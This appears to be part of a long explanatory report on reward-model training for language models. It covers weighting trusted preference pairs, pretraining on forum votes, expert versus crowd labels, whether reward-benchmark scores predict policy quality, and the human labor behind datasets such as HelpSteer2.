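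A developer who has trusted STEM pairs could also simply train on them. To test this, the team started with 33,000 Arena votes and a set of STEM pairs, ranging from a quarter of the 6,796 available to all of them. It either trained on the whole set in the ordinary way, used the whole set as a target for learning weights, or kept 250 pairs as the target and trained on the rest. Splitting the set gave the lowest test loss at every size, so most of the trusted pairs were more useful as training data, but setting aside 250 to guide the weights still improved the result.

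Learned weights also helped with deliberate noise. Arena had flagged 10,000 votes as coming from bots or hostile users, and mixing them with genuine votes could harm the reward model, especially when genuine votes were few. Weighting repaired the damage in almost every mixture, and the flagged votes tended to lose weight as the weighting went on.

Giving each vote its own weight makes it easy to overfit a target of a few thousand pairs. With all 155,577 votes and the Expert target, the first few adjustments to the weights lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it again. The team used 100 separate pairs to decide when to stop. It also tried a simpler rule, with only 4,609 parameters, that predicts a vote's weight from the text of the prompt and responses. The rule worked about as well, and it still helped when applied to new votes and to reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. The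 training data in these transfer tests included 5,000 STEM pairs, so some of the benefit may come from giving those pairs more weight.

### "Expert" prompts and ordinary voters

The name of the second target, "Expert", is misleading because the votes came from Arena's users, whose qualifications nobody checked. Arena selected these pairs, about 5.5% of its data, because their prompts were sophisticated and specific to a field. A lower loss on this target means the reward model better predicts how Arena users vote on difficult questions, which may differ from how experts would judge the answers.

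This also limits what the team's experiment with AI labels can show. Google's Gemini 3 Flash relabeled the Arena pairs and agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time. The team then trained reward models on 45,000 human votes, 110,000 Gemini labels for other pairs, or both, with Expert as the target.

Without learned weights, the human votes alone did better than Gemini's more numerous labels, and adding Gemini's labels to them did not improve the result. When a trusted set was used to learn how much weight to give each label, Gemini's labels came much closer to the human votes, and the combination did best.

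But when Gemini and a user disagree about a hard technical question, Gemini may be right. The Expert target would still count Gemini's label as an error, because it uses users' votes as the ground truth. The experiment shows that weighting can adapt AI labels to a group of voters, but it can't show whether the labels or the votes are accurate.

### Forum votes first, human labels second

Reward models can also be trained on a large dataset first and a higher-quality one second. In *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba and Fudan University, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) first trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They counted the answer with more net upvotes as the better one. They then fine-tuned each model on an ordinary preference dataset. Researchers at Anthropic had tried a similar approach in 2021, but they used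 only 5,000 human labels and tested on the same kind of data.

The table shows results, adjusted for response length and formatting, for models with 72 billion parameters. The first two score columns are averages over eight tests with objective answers, covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and following instructions. The last two give accuracy in predicting Arena votes.

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Objective tests, no forum votes | Objective tests, forum votes first | Arena votes, no forum votes | Arena votes, forum votes first |
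|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 69.7 | 74.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| RLHFlow mixture | 800,000 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 68.1 | 68.9 |

Training on forum votes first helped most with the small dataset, HelpSteer2. A model trained on the votes and then on HelpSteer2's 7,000 pairs beat one trained only on 100,000 GPT-4 labels. It still scored below the model trained on 800,000 mixed pairs, which led both sets of tests even without forum votes. With the same starting model, the large mixture beat the small, carefully curated dataset by more than 8 points on objective questions.

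In *WorldPM*, models trained on forum votes learned to recognize errors better than to predict taste. As the number of votes grew, the models became steadily better at spotting deliberately flawed answers, and the largest model also improved on all the objective tests. But the loss on Arena votes, HelpSteer2 ratings and GPT-4's labels soon stopped falling or rose. The paper calls the HelpSteer2 ratings "expert annotations", although NVIDIA used general raters for that dataset.

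Differences in style may explain part of this. Early in training, the models correctly predicted 82% of the forum pairs in which users preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. More data improved accuracy on the second group without reducing it on the first, so the models learned from the large number of votes to rely less on length. That would make them less accurate for raters who do favor long answers.

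The source of the votes mattered too. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. The StackExchange model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, the Reddit model 77.0 and the Quora model 69.0. Removing pairs whose labels conflicted with an existing 72B reward model raised the Quora model's score to 85.4, but the StackExchange model's only to 84.9.

The filter may have removed many bad labels from Quora, but it also made the remaining labels reflect the reward model's own standard. Models trained on the rejected StackExchange pairs did far worse than guessing, much like models trained on the HH-RLHF labels that ten reward models rejected. Wang and colleagues conclude that many of these votes reflect real disagreement, and left the 15 million StackExchange pairs unfiltered.

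Pretraining the reward model on forum votes also improved the policy trained with it. The team fine-tuned two 72B reward models on Alibaba's private preference data, after pretraining one of them on the votes, and used each to train a policy. The policy trained with the pretrained reward model scored between 1.1 and 7.9 points higher than the other on five internal benchmarks, with the largest gain in coding.

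## Studies in which experts and non-experts label the same items

Neither NVIDIA nor Skywork had experts and non-experts label the same pairs. Other researchers have, on subjects from fiction to factual accuracy, and they mostly compared the labels themselves. Their clearest results concern errors and tastes that non-experts share, and they also found that experts often disagree with one another. No published study appears to have trained matched reward models on experts' and crowd annotators' preference labels for the same responses.

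### What a direct test would require

Experts and non-experts would judge the same pairs of responses, with the same instructions, tools and time. Researchers would then train one reward model on each set of labels, starting from the same language model, and repeat the training several times to measure how much the scores vary by chance. Each group would need many raters, because with only one or two, a difference in personal taste could look like an effect of expertise.

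Comparing equal numbers of labels would show how much better an expert label is, but testing whether it is worth the price requires equal budgets, so that the cheaper group labels more pairs. If errors are random, the earlier calculation predicts the break-even point. Suppose experts are right on 90% of pairs and crowd annotators on 80%. Their labels then have signals of 0.8 and 0.6, which makes one expert label worth (0.8/0.6)², or about 1.8, crowd labels. Experts would be worth hiring only if they charged less than about 1.8 times as much per label. This formula doesn't apply if the crowd annotators share an error, and a developer would then need to run the equal-budget comparison.

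Designing the test set is the hardest part of these studies. If experts decide which test responses are better, a reward model trained on expert labels scores higher for matching the experts' tastes and mistakes. The right answers should come from a source independent of both the expert and non-expert labelers, such as automatic tests for programs, checked proofs, or errors researchers planted in the responses.

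### Four non-experts for one expert

The closest precedent, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), doesn't involve preferences. Six experts had already rated how strongly news headlines expressed each of six emotions, and how positive or negative the headlines were overall. The team paid $2 for 7,000 ratings from non-experts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, collecting ten ratings of each kind for each of 100 of these headlines.

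A single expert's ratings had an average correlation of 0.60 with those of the other experts. The figure was 0.43 for a single non-expert and 0.61 for the average of four non-experts. The result that four non-experts equal one expert comes from these figures, but the number needed varied widely by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten non-experts had a slightly lower correlation than one expert (0.69 against 0.71).

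Snow and colleagues also trained a simple model on each set of labels, which makes their study more useful here than most later ones. The model predicted a headline's emotions from its individual words. They trained it on the 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others, using the average of the remaining five experts' labels as the correct answer.

| Labels used for training | Average correlation with the experts |
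|---|---|
| One expert | 0.122 |
| One non-expert rating per headline | 0.137 |
| Ten non-expert ratings per headline, averaged | 0.191 |

On five of the seven scales, a model trained on a single set of non-expert ratings did better than one trained on a single expert's ratings. The test was based on expert opinion, which should favor the model trained on an expert, so bias in the test set can't easily explain this result. The researchers suggest that individual raters, including experts, have strong personal biases. Each expert set came from one person, but a non-expert set could combine ratings from several people, whose biases would partly cancel out. If this explanation is right, the advantage came from having a variety of raters, and a set combining several experts might have done better still. All three correlations are very low, so the experiment is weak evidence about modern reward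 models.

Another of their tasks shows that an experts' answer key can contain errors. Non-experts decided which meaning of "president" applied in 177 passages, and their majority vote differed from the experts' key only once. In that passage, the key had wrongly classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and nine of the ten non-experts voted against it.

### What MultiPref can and cannot show

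MultiPref comes closer to the direct test because it contains preferences between chatbot responses. According to *ResponseRank*, two people with a relevant graduate degree and two crowd annotators labeled each of its 10,461 pairs. Researchers could train one reward model on the experts' labels and another on the crowd's, but they have used the data in other ways. *ResponseRank* trained on one of the four labels, drawn at random for each pair. Zhang and colleagues trained on all the labels or on a single label that combined them. They found that raters disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of the pairs. *PLC-DPO* (2026) sorted the pairs by whether the raters agreed, without separating experts from the crowd.

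The standard test labels couldn't settle the matter either, because they are a majority vote of all four raters, two from each group. A reward model trained on either group's labels would therefore be tested partly on its own raters' opinions.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared expert and crowd labels on the same pairs. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of the pairs, counting a tie as a third option. To avoid having to resolve these disagreements, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd annotators agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

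Chance could produce most of the large effect that expertise appears to have in these figures. Suppose expertise makes no difference, and every rater picks the most popular of the three labels two thirds of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Any two raters then agree on half the items, as MultiPref's experts do. If two raters agree on a label and two other raters also agree on one, the two pairs would still give different labels about 20% of the time. When the most popular label favors one response, the pairs would favor opposite responses about 10% of the time. Both percentages would be lower if disagreements cluster on hard items, so some effect of expertise may remain.

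Jha's second dataset, the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, gives another reason for caution. Its two groups of labelers were its creators and experts they had recruited. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels in 30.5% and named opposite winners in 8.5%. These two qualified groups differed about as much as MultiPref's experts and crowd annotators did.

MultiPref's individual labels allow a better test. When two raters prefer one response and two prefer the other, the four can divide in three ways, and in only one of these do both experts disagree with both crowd workers. If expertise made no difference, that division would account for a third of the even splits. A much larger share would be evidence that the groups have different standards. Jha does not report this share.

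Some evidence suggests that expert and crowd labels differ systematically. Jha had three language models judge MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more often with the crowd's majority than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This could be because the models' preferences are closer to the crowd's or because the crowd's majority labels contain less random error, and Jha does not determine the cause.

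The six chatbots in MultiPref ranked in the same order by the experts' labels as by the crowd's. Jha conjectures that differences between the labels may matter more when training a reward model, because training uses the label of each pair. This is probably too pessimistic about random differences, which average out in training much as they do in a ranking, but differences that consistently favor one kind of response would remain.

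### Errors and tastes that non-experts share

Factual errors are a clear example of something experts and non-experts label consistently differently. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues described earlier, crowd annotators and the researchers labeled answers language models had written in different tones. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error.

| Tone of the answer | Crowd annotators | Researchers |
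|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the crowd annotators found the reverse. If the researchers were right, a developer who relied on the crowd's error rates would choose the less accurate tone. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five writing styles, so their individual percentages are imprecise, but sampling error can't explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

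The researchers were not specialists in the subjects of the answers, but they checked carefully and knew what the experiment was about. The crowd annotators were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but this takes time, and paid raters have reason to work quickly. The result is therefore better evidence for paying people to check facts than for hiring people with degrees. If the team combined several annotators' marks by majority vote, as in its companion experiment, it may also have discarded errors that only one annotator caught.

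Experts and non-experts can prefer different fiction. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon asked people and AI models to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one without knowing which was which. The experts were 28 writers from graduate programs in creative writing, and the non-experts were 516 college-educated readers recruited online. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

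| AI passages | Experts who found the AI passage better written | General readers who did |
|---|---|---|
| From models given only instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| From a model also trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The first row follows from the odds ratios in the paper (0.13 and 1.82), and the second row gives the paper's own estimates. For models that had only instructions and examples, experts and general readers had opposite preferences. General readers also agreed with each other far less than experts did (a kappa of 0.08 versus 0.41), so their labels contained much more random variation.

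The general readers were not necessarily wrong, since the right labels depend on whether a developer wants to please them or literary editors. The experts may also have been biased because they wrote the human passages, although none judged their own work. They tended to reject passages that an AI detector could identify, while general readers did so much less. After the AI was trained on an author's books, both groups preferred its passages, and the detector identified only 3% of them. How much the choice of raters matters therefore depends on the responses they compare.

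Other studies also find differences that random error doesn't explain well. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports that a group of mostly lay readers prioritized rich language and readability when judging stories, while other readers weighed the text's features differently. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), 238 survey participants had no strong preference between two versions of some questions about political trust, but most of the 13 experts preferred the same version of all three questions.

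### Medicine, law, science and programming

Medical studies often use both experts and non-experts as raters but ask them different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same AI answers to 30 patients' posts. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, and the lay people rated how trustworthy, understandable and useful the answers seemed. Because the questions differed, the scores can't show which group would provide better preference labels.

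*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, measured agreement among experts and among lay raters on how far responses soothed the user, offered a new perspective or endorsed the user's view. The two experts' weighted kappas were 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40, while lay raters' agreement was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. The lay figures use a different statistic and a different set of responses, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The experts may also have agreed more because they shared a clearer definition of the three qualities, and training could give other raters the same definition.

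Clinical experience improves performance on clinical tasks. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric hospital, experts outscored medical trainees on all five objective measures, by 4 to 21 percentage points. But the comparison group was trainees rather than crowd annotators, and the task was carrying out an examination rather than choosing between two written answers. Expertise may add little when the question is easy. In *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs* (2025), 49 healthcare evaluators made 695 choices between models' answers to medical questions from Reddit. The questions were easy for the models, and the paper attributes the evaluators' choices largely to personal preference.

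*Eeyore* (2025) trained a model to simulate a person with depression. It collected 317 preference labels from ten mental health professionals and used 250 of them for a final round of DPO. Non-experts didn't label the same responses, so the experiment can't show what the professionals' expertise added.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a legal dataset that is more useful for a future comparison. The researchers took 30 tasks of the kind that large law firms handle and prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write responses at three levels of quality, so the intended order did not depend on the raters. Practicing attorneys compared pairs of responses 1,530 times and gave 1,539 scores using rubrics, lists of criteria that legal experts had written for each task.

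The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, and took less than half the time. Because the same kind of expert gave both sets of judgments, the way a developer asks the question can matter a great deal even when the raters are well qualified. The rubrics may also not have measured the qualities that the prompts changed.

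The correlation of 0.908 comes from combining about 51 comparisons per task, and individual comparisons were much less reliable. Attorneys chose the response meant to be better 66.9% of the time. If the intended order was always right and errors were random, it would take about nine such labels to match one accurate label. Some responses that the team meant to be worse may have been better, in which case the attorneys were accurate more than 66.9% of the time.

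Yang and colleagues did not include non-lawyers. If crowd annotators judged the same pairs under the same instructions, researchers could compare both groups' judgments with a ranking that neither group chose. But the dataset has only 30 tasks, probably too few to train a general reward model on each group's labels.

In science, a degree in the right field doesn't guarantee expertise on a particular question. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five people with advanced degrees, four of them computer scientists, to rank AI-written research reports. Ranking three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. The experts agreed only 55.0% of the time, with ties allowed, compared with 68% to 84% on similar benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues also varied how well the experts knew each topic, including by having them judge answers to their own questions, and concluded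 that depth of expertise affected their assessments. A hiring rule based on degrees, like the one for HelpSteer3's STEM part, doesn't measure how well someone knows a particular topic.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared programmers' and non-programmers' preference labels on the same items, although programming should be the easiest field for such a comparison. Automatic tests can determine which program is correct without relying on either group's judgment.

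### When experts differ from each other

The direct test assumes that experts share a standard that a reward model can learn. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well one expert's judgments predict another's. Two PhD-level researchers and three language models each rated the same 2,000 AI-generated research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's labels for 320 requests and tested it on the other 80. All the reward models started from the same 27-billion-parameter language model.

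The table shows how often each reward model put two ideas in the order that a PhD researcher had given them.

| Source of training labels | Accuracy on PhD 1's labels | Accuracy on PhD 2's labels |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

A model trained on a PhD's own labels predicted that person's preferences best, but a model trained on the other PhD's labels did nearly as well. The gap was 1.9 points for PhD 1 and 5.3 points for PhD 2. With 80 test requests, the smaller gap could be due to chance. In a direct test of expert and crowd labels, a difference of only 2 to 5 points between the reward models could therefore come from the particular people in each group rather than their expertise.

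Two people are too few to show how much experts differ in general. The PhD students in the pilot study came from the team's own lab, and if the two in the main study did too, shared training may have made their preferences unusually similar. The language models' labels transferred much less well than the PhDs', but this gap reflects differences in method as well as taste. The language models scored ideas on a list of criteria, while the PhDs gave one overall rating. The reward models trained on the language models' labels were also given a literature review that the others were not.

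Gu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a policy that writes research ideas. PhD 1 preferred their own policy's idea to one from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and PhD 2 did so in 17 of 30. Chance could easily produce either result. Neither PhD compared the two policies with each other, so it is unknown whether either would notice the difference between a policy trained to their own taste and one trained to the other's.

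*TIGER* shows that training a separate reward model for each rater is practical with a few hundred requests. Researchers could run the direct test the same way by replacing the five individuals with a group of experts and a group of crowd annotators, and by using correct answers from outside both groups. They would also have to decide how to handle real disagreements among the experts. If half the experts choose a bold idea over a safe one 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time, a reward model trained on all their labels will score the two ideas equally, which matches neither half. Developers have to keep an expert's labels separate to learn that person's taste, and they need labels from many members of a profession to learn a standard for all of it.

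## Whether better reward-model scores lead to better trained models

When NVIDIA trained policies with three of its reward models, the one with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy. Other studies find that reward models with very low benchmark scores usually produce poor policies, but that score differences among good reward models predict little about policy quality. Most comparisons of small and large preference datasets report only benchmark scores, so they give limited evidence about which datasets lead to better policies.

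### Three reward models, three policies

Wang and colleagues trained each policy from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the others. The reward models were HelpSteer3's Multilingual model, its English model (trained on the General, STEM and Code parts) and an older NVIDIA model trained on HelpSteer2 data. AI judges then graded the policies on Arena Hard (500 difficult prompts from Arena users) and WildBench (1,024 varied real-world prompts).

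| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy on Arena Hard | Policy on WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 62.4 | 52.5 |
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| English | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Older model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 58.9 |

JudgeBench ranked the best of the three reward models first, but it ranked the Multilingual model above the older one. Arena Hard's margin of error is about 2 points, far too small to explain the gaps.

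The training prompts, as well as the reward models, may have affected the results. Wang and colleagues trained each policy on prompts from its own reward model's training set, so the Multilingual policy was trained on non-English prompts and then tested mostly in English.

The AI judges' bias toward certain styles may also have affected the results. On RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, where style favors the good answer, the older model scored 92.2, the English model 92.1 and the Multilingual model 86.5. On the Hard comparisons, the older model scored 48.0, slightly worse than guessing, yet it trained the second-best policy. If Arena Hard's judge gives higher scores to long, formatted answers, a reward model with the same bias has an advantage on that benchmark, and the Multilingual model's resistance to length doesn't help it.

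### Flaws in RewardBench

HelpSteer2's reputation rests largely on its results on RewardBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues later criticized. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, the correct solution often puts the final answer in a box, while the incorrect one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A reward model that scores boxed answers higher can get these questions right without checking the mathematics. GPT-4 chose the better response for some of the difficult chat questions, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. This would have put models trained on HelpSteer2 at a disadvantage, because its labels came from people. The best models also score above 95%, which makes them hard to tell apart.

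Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared the RewardBench scores of 31 leading open reward models with their averages on seven newer benchmarks. The scores were positively correlated, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, results on the newer benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. For example, ArmoRM scored 90.4 on RewardBench, while Skywork's new 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 85.2. Yet the Skywork model had the higher average across a set of seven benchmarks that included RewardBench (70.9 against 67.4).

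Liu and colleagues also found that 16 of RewardBench's top 20 models used the same base model or very similar training data. The top 20 scores therefore represent far fewer than 20 independent successes.

### Studies that trained policies

Newer benchmarks avoid some of these flaws, but only training policies can show whether higher scores on them lead to better policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this with nine leading reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Each reward model scored 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt with a lower-ranked one and trained a policy on the pairs with DPO. Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies with one another and with unaltered Llama models.

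The best measure in the researchers' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, was how accurately a reward model predicted Arena users' votes. This measure had a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' ratings, while RewardBench had a negative correlation. With only nine policies, however, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Trying many measures and relying on Arena users for both the benchmark's votes and the policies' ratings probably also raised the figure.

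One of the nine reward models was the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model that had led RewardBench in June 2024. The policy trained with it was rated 1172, no better than the starting model's 1178, given margins of error of about 9 points. The best policy was rated 1216, so users would prefer it to the HelpSteer2 model's policy about 56% of the time. The experiment used only DPO and a single small starting model, so the HelpSteer2 model might do better with a different training method or starting model.

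*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested two uses of reward models, one of which was best-of-N sampling. In that test, 113 reward models each picked one of 16 responses to each prompt, all from the same language model. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the responses they picked.

The team then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Every policy started from an early version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. That early version averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

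| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on data that included Tulu's preference pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's pairs | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

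RewardBench 2 scores clearly distinguished the reward models that the team had spoiled with flipped labels. Among the first nine models, scores differed by up to almost 19 points, but the resulting policies performed practically the same. The three models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking responses, but their policies barely improved on the starting point. Across the 14 reward models without flipped labels, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score is about −0.7. This figure depends heavily on which models the team included, but it shows that choosing a reward model by its leaderboard score can go badly wrong when the policy comes from a different model family.

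Later work also finds weak correlations. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, found that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one did not necessarily produce the best.

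### Responses the benchmark never tested

A benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, mostly from other models. During training, the policy generates new responses and shifts toward whatever scores well, including responses that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged, which is probably one reason benchmarks predict its results better than those of training.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on the source of the responses. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's responses ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy it was meant to train. Another, trained only on the policy's own responses, ranked 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. The researchers found that reward models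 with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own trained the policy poorly.

The *Nemotron-Cascade* team found that policy training often became unstable or collapsed on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, so the team trained the policy only on prompts from that data. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the rating of the policy trained with it better than its average score did, perhaps because the policy exploits any weakness it encounters.

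A reward model can also pick the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than a point. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose. Gemini 3 Pro compared each reward model's written reasons with reference explanations, which for HelpSteer3 combined the human annotators' judgments. When RRM-32B chose the right HelpSteer3 response, its reasoning was unsound 59.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

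Across Lai and colleagues' reward models, ordinary accuracy correlated only weakly to moderately with policy performance, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. When they counted an answer as correct only if the reasons were also sound, the correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. These high figures need confirmation because they come from only a handful of reward models, including one that failed badly and two that the researchers had trained specifically to give sound reasons.

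### The spread of the scores

Reinforcement learning depends on the distances between scores as well as their order, whereas accuracy depends only on their order. Suppose a policy usually writes one of three responses, which are good, fair or bad. One reward model scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Both rank the responses perfectly and would pick the same one in best-of-N. But in reinforcement learning, how much the policy changes depends on how far each score is from the average, so the first reward model changes it much less.

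Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows in proportion to

(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, measured on the policy's own responses. If the variance falls to a thousandth, the minimum time rises tenfold. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a slow teacher for another.

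The researchers tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, again using ArmoRM as the stand-in for true quality. They put all the reward models on a common scale so that none had an advantage just from giving larger scores. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with improvement in true quality was 0.83 for variance, −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs, and 0.94 for a combination of variance and accuracy. The correlation for accuracy was negative in large part because of one artificial reward model, which the researchers had made perfectly accurate but with scores that were close together. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, where true quality stopped rising sooner under the less accurate reward models and sometimes fell.

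Noisy labels could therefore do more harm than accuracy figures suggest, because the smaller gaps they leave between scores could slow policy training.

Some reward-model mistakes can help training, even though an accuracy benchmark would count them as failures. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy that often produced a mediocre response worth 0.8 and rarely the best one, worth 1. With correct scores, the policy first settled on the mediocre response and stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored that response as −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

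### Which dataset comparisons include policies

Malik and colleagues provide the closest comparison between a smaller curated dataset and a larger one. They trained reward models from the same Tulu model on either Skywork's 80,000 curated pairs or Tulu's 270,000 pairs, which GPT-4o had labeled. With identical training settings, the Skywork reward model scored 65.6 on RewardBench 2, while two runs on the Tulu pairs scored 60.0 and 59.1. After PPO, however, the policy trained with the Skywork reward model scored lower, at 58.5, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for the other two.

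The reward model trained on the smaller dataset scored higher on the benchmark but produced a worse policy. However, the PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, which favored the larger dataset. Training on only part of either dataset gave worse reward models, and combining the two gave better ones. AI models labeled most or all of the pairs in both datasets, so the experiment provides little evidence about careful human labels.

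A few other comparisons include policies:

- OpenAI's 2019 experiments compared policies trained on different numbers of labels, with inconsistent results for summarization.
- NVIDIA's English reward model, with about 32,000 pairs, trained a better policy than the older model with HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000, but the two also differed in starting model and prompts.
- The 2025 studies of selected subsets trained policies, but without a reward model.
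- *WorldPM* reported better policies after pretraining a reward model on 15 million forum votes. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team started from the same pretrained model and found no gain on RewardBench (94.1, against 95.2 without the votes), but did not report a matching comparison of policies.

The best-known results are based only on benchmark scores. These include HelpSteer2's lead over three older datasets, the benefit of filtering its annotations, HelpSteer3's lead over larger public mixtures, and Skywork's success with 1.8% of its curated pairs.

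Malik and colleagues' 17 policies give a rough idea of how much such leads improve a policy. Their Tulu-based reward models with RewardBench scores between about 76 and 86 produced almost equally good policies when the training data included Tulu's pairs, while one that scored 68 produced a clearly worse policy. On that scale, HelpSteer2's lead over the first HelpSteer (88.8 against 66.1) would probably produce a better policy. Its lead over Open Assistant (79.1) might not, and the 1.4 points gained by filtering would be too small to matter.

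## What small datasets cost in human labor

HelpSteer2 has about a sixteenth as many pairs as HH-RLHF, but its raters probably read at least as much text. The number of released pairs is therefore a poor measure of the labor that went into a dataset. A developer choosing between experts and crowd annotators needs to know the full price of a usable label and how much a reward model can learn from it.

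### Judgments behind the released pairs

An average of 3.41 people rated each HelpSteer2 response, according to Wang and colleagues. That makes about 73,000 ratings for 21,362 responses, twice as many ratings as in the first HelpSteer. NVIDIA added raters two at a time when the first three disagreed, so the average implies that about one response in five got extra raters.

The true total is probably higher. The final dataset keeps three ratings per response, or about 64,000, after filtering removed roughly half of all annotations. If an annotation here means one rating, raters produced about 128,000 ratings, or six for every released response. The extra ones presumably came from raters whom Scale AI removed and from prompts that NVIDIA deleted. Each rating consisted of scores on five attributes, and at least two people reviewed it. The ratings that NVIDIA kept therefore required about 128,000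 reviews or more.

HH-RLHF has about 169,000 comparisons. The rater chatting with Anthropic's model picked the response that continued the conversation, so each comparison probably has only one label. Each HH-RLHF comparison involves reading two responses, while a HelpSteer2 rating covers one, so HH-RLHF's raters read far more responses. But HelpSteer2's responses are almost five times as long. Multiplying the number of readings by the average response length gives about 105 million characters for HH-RLHF and between 109 and 191 million for HelpSteer2. This estimate leaves out the prompts, the reviews and the messages that Anthropic's raters wrote.

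| Dataset | Pairs | Human judgments | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,000 | Probably one choice per pair | About 30 regular workers and a larger pool |
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | Mostly one choice per pair | About 80 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | 73,000 to 128,000 ratings of single responses | About 1,000 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 121,000 to 202,000 choices, not counting deleted pairs | More than 6,400 |
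| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | Roughly 100,000 choices | Fewer than 20, plus some of the authors |

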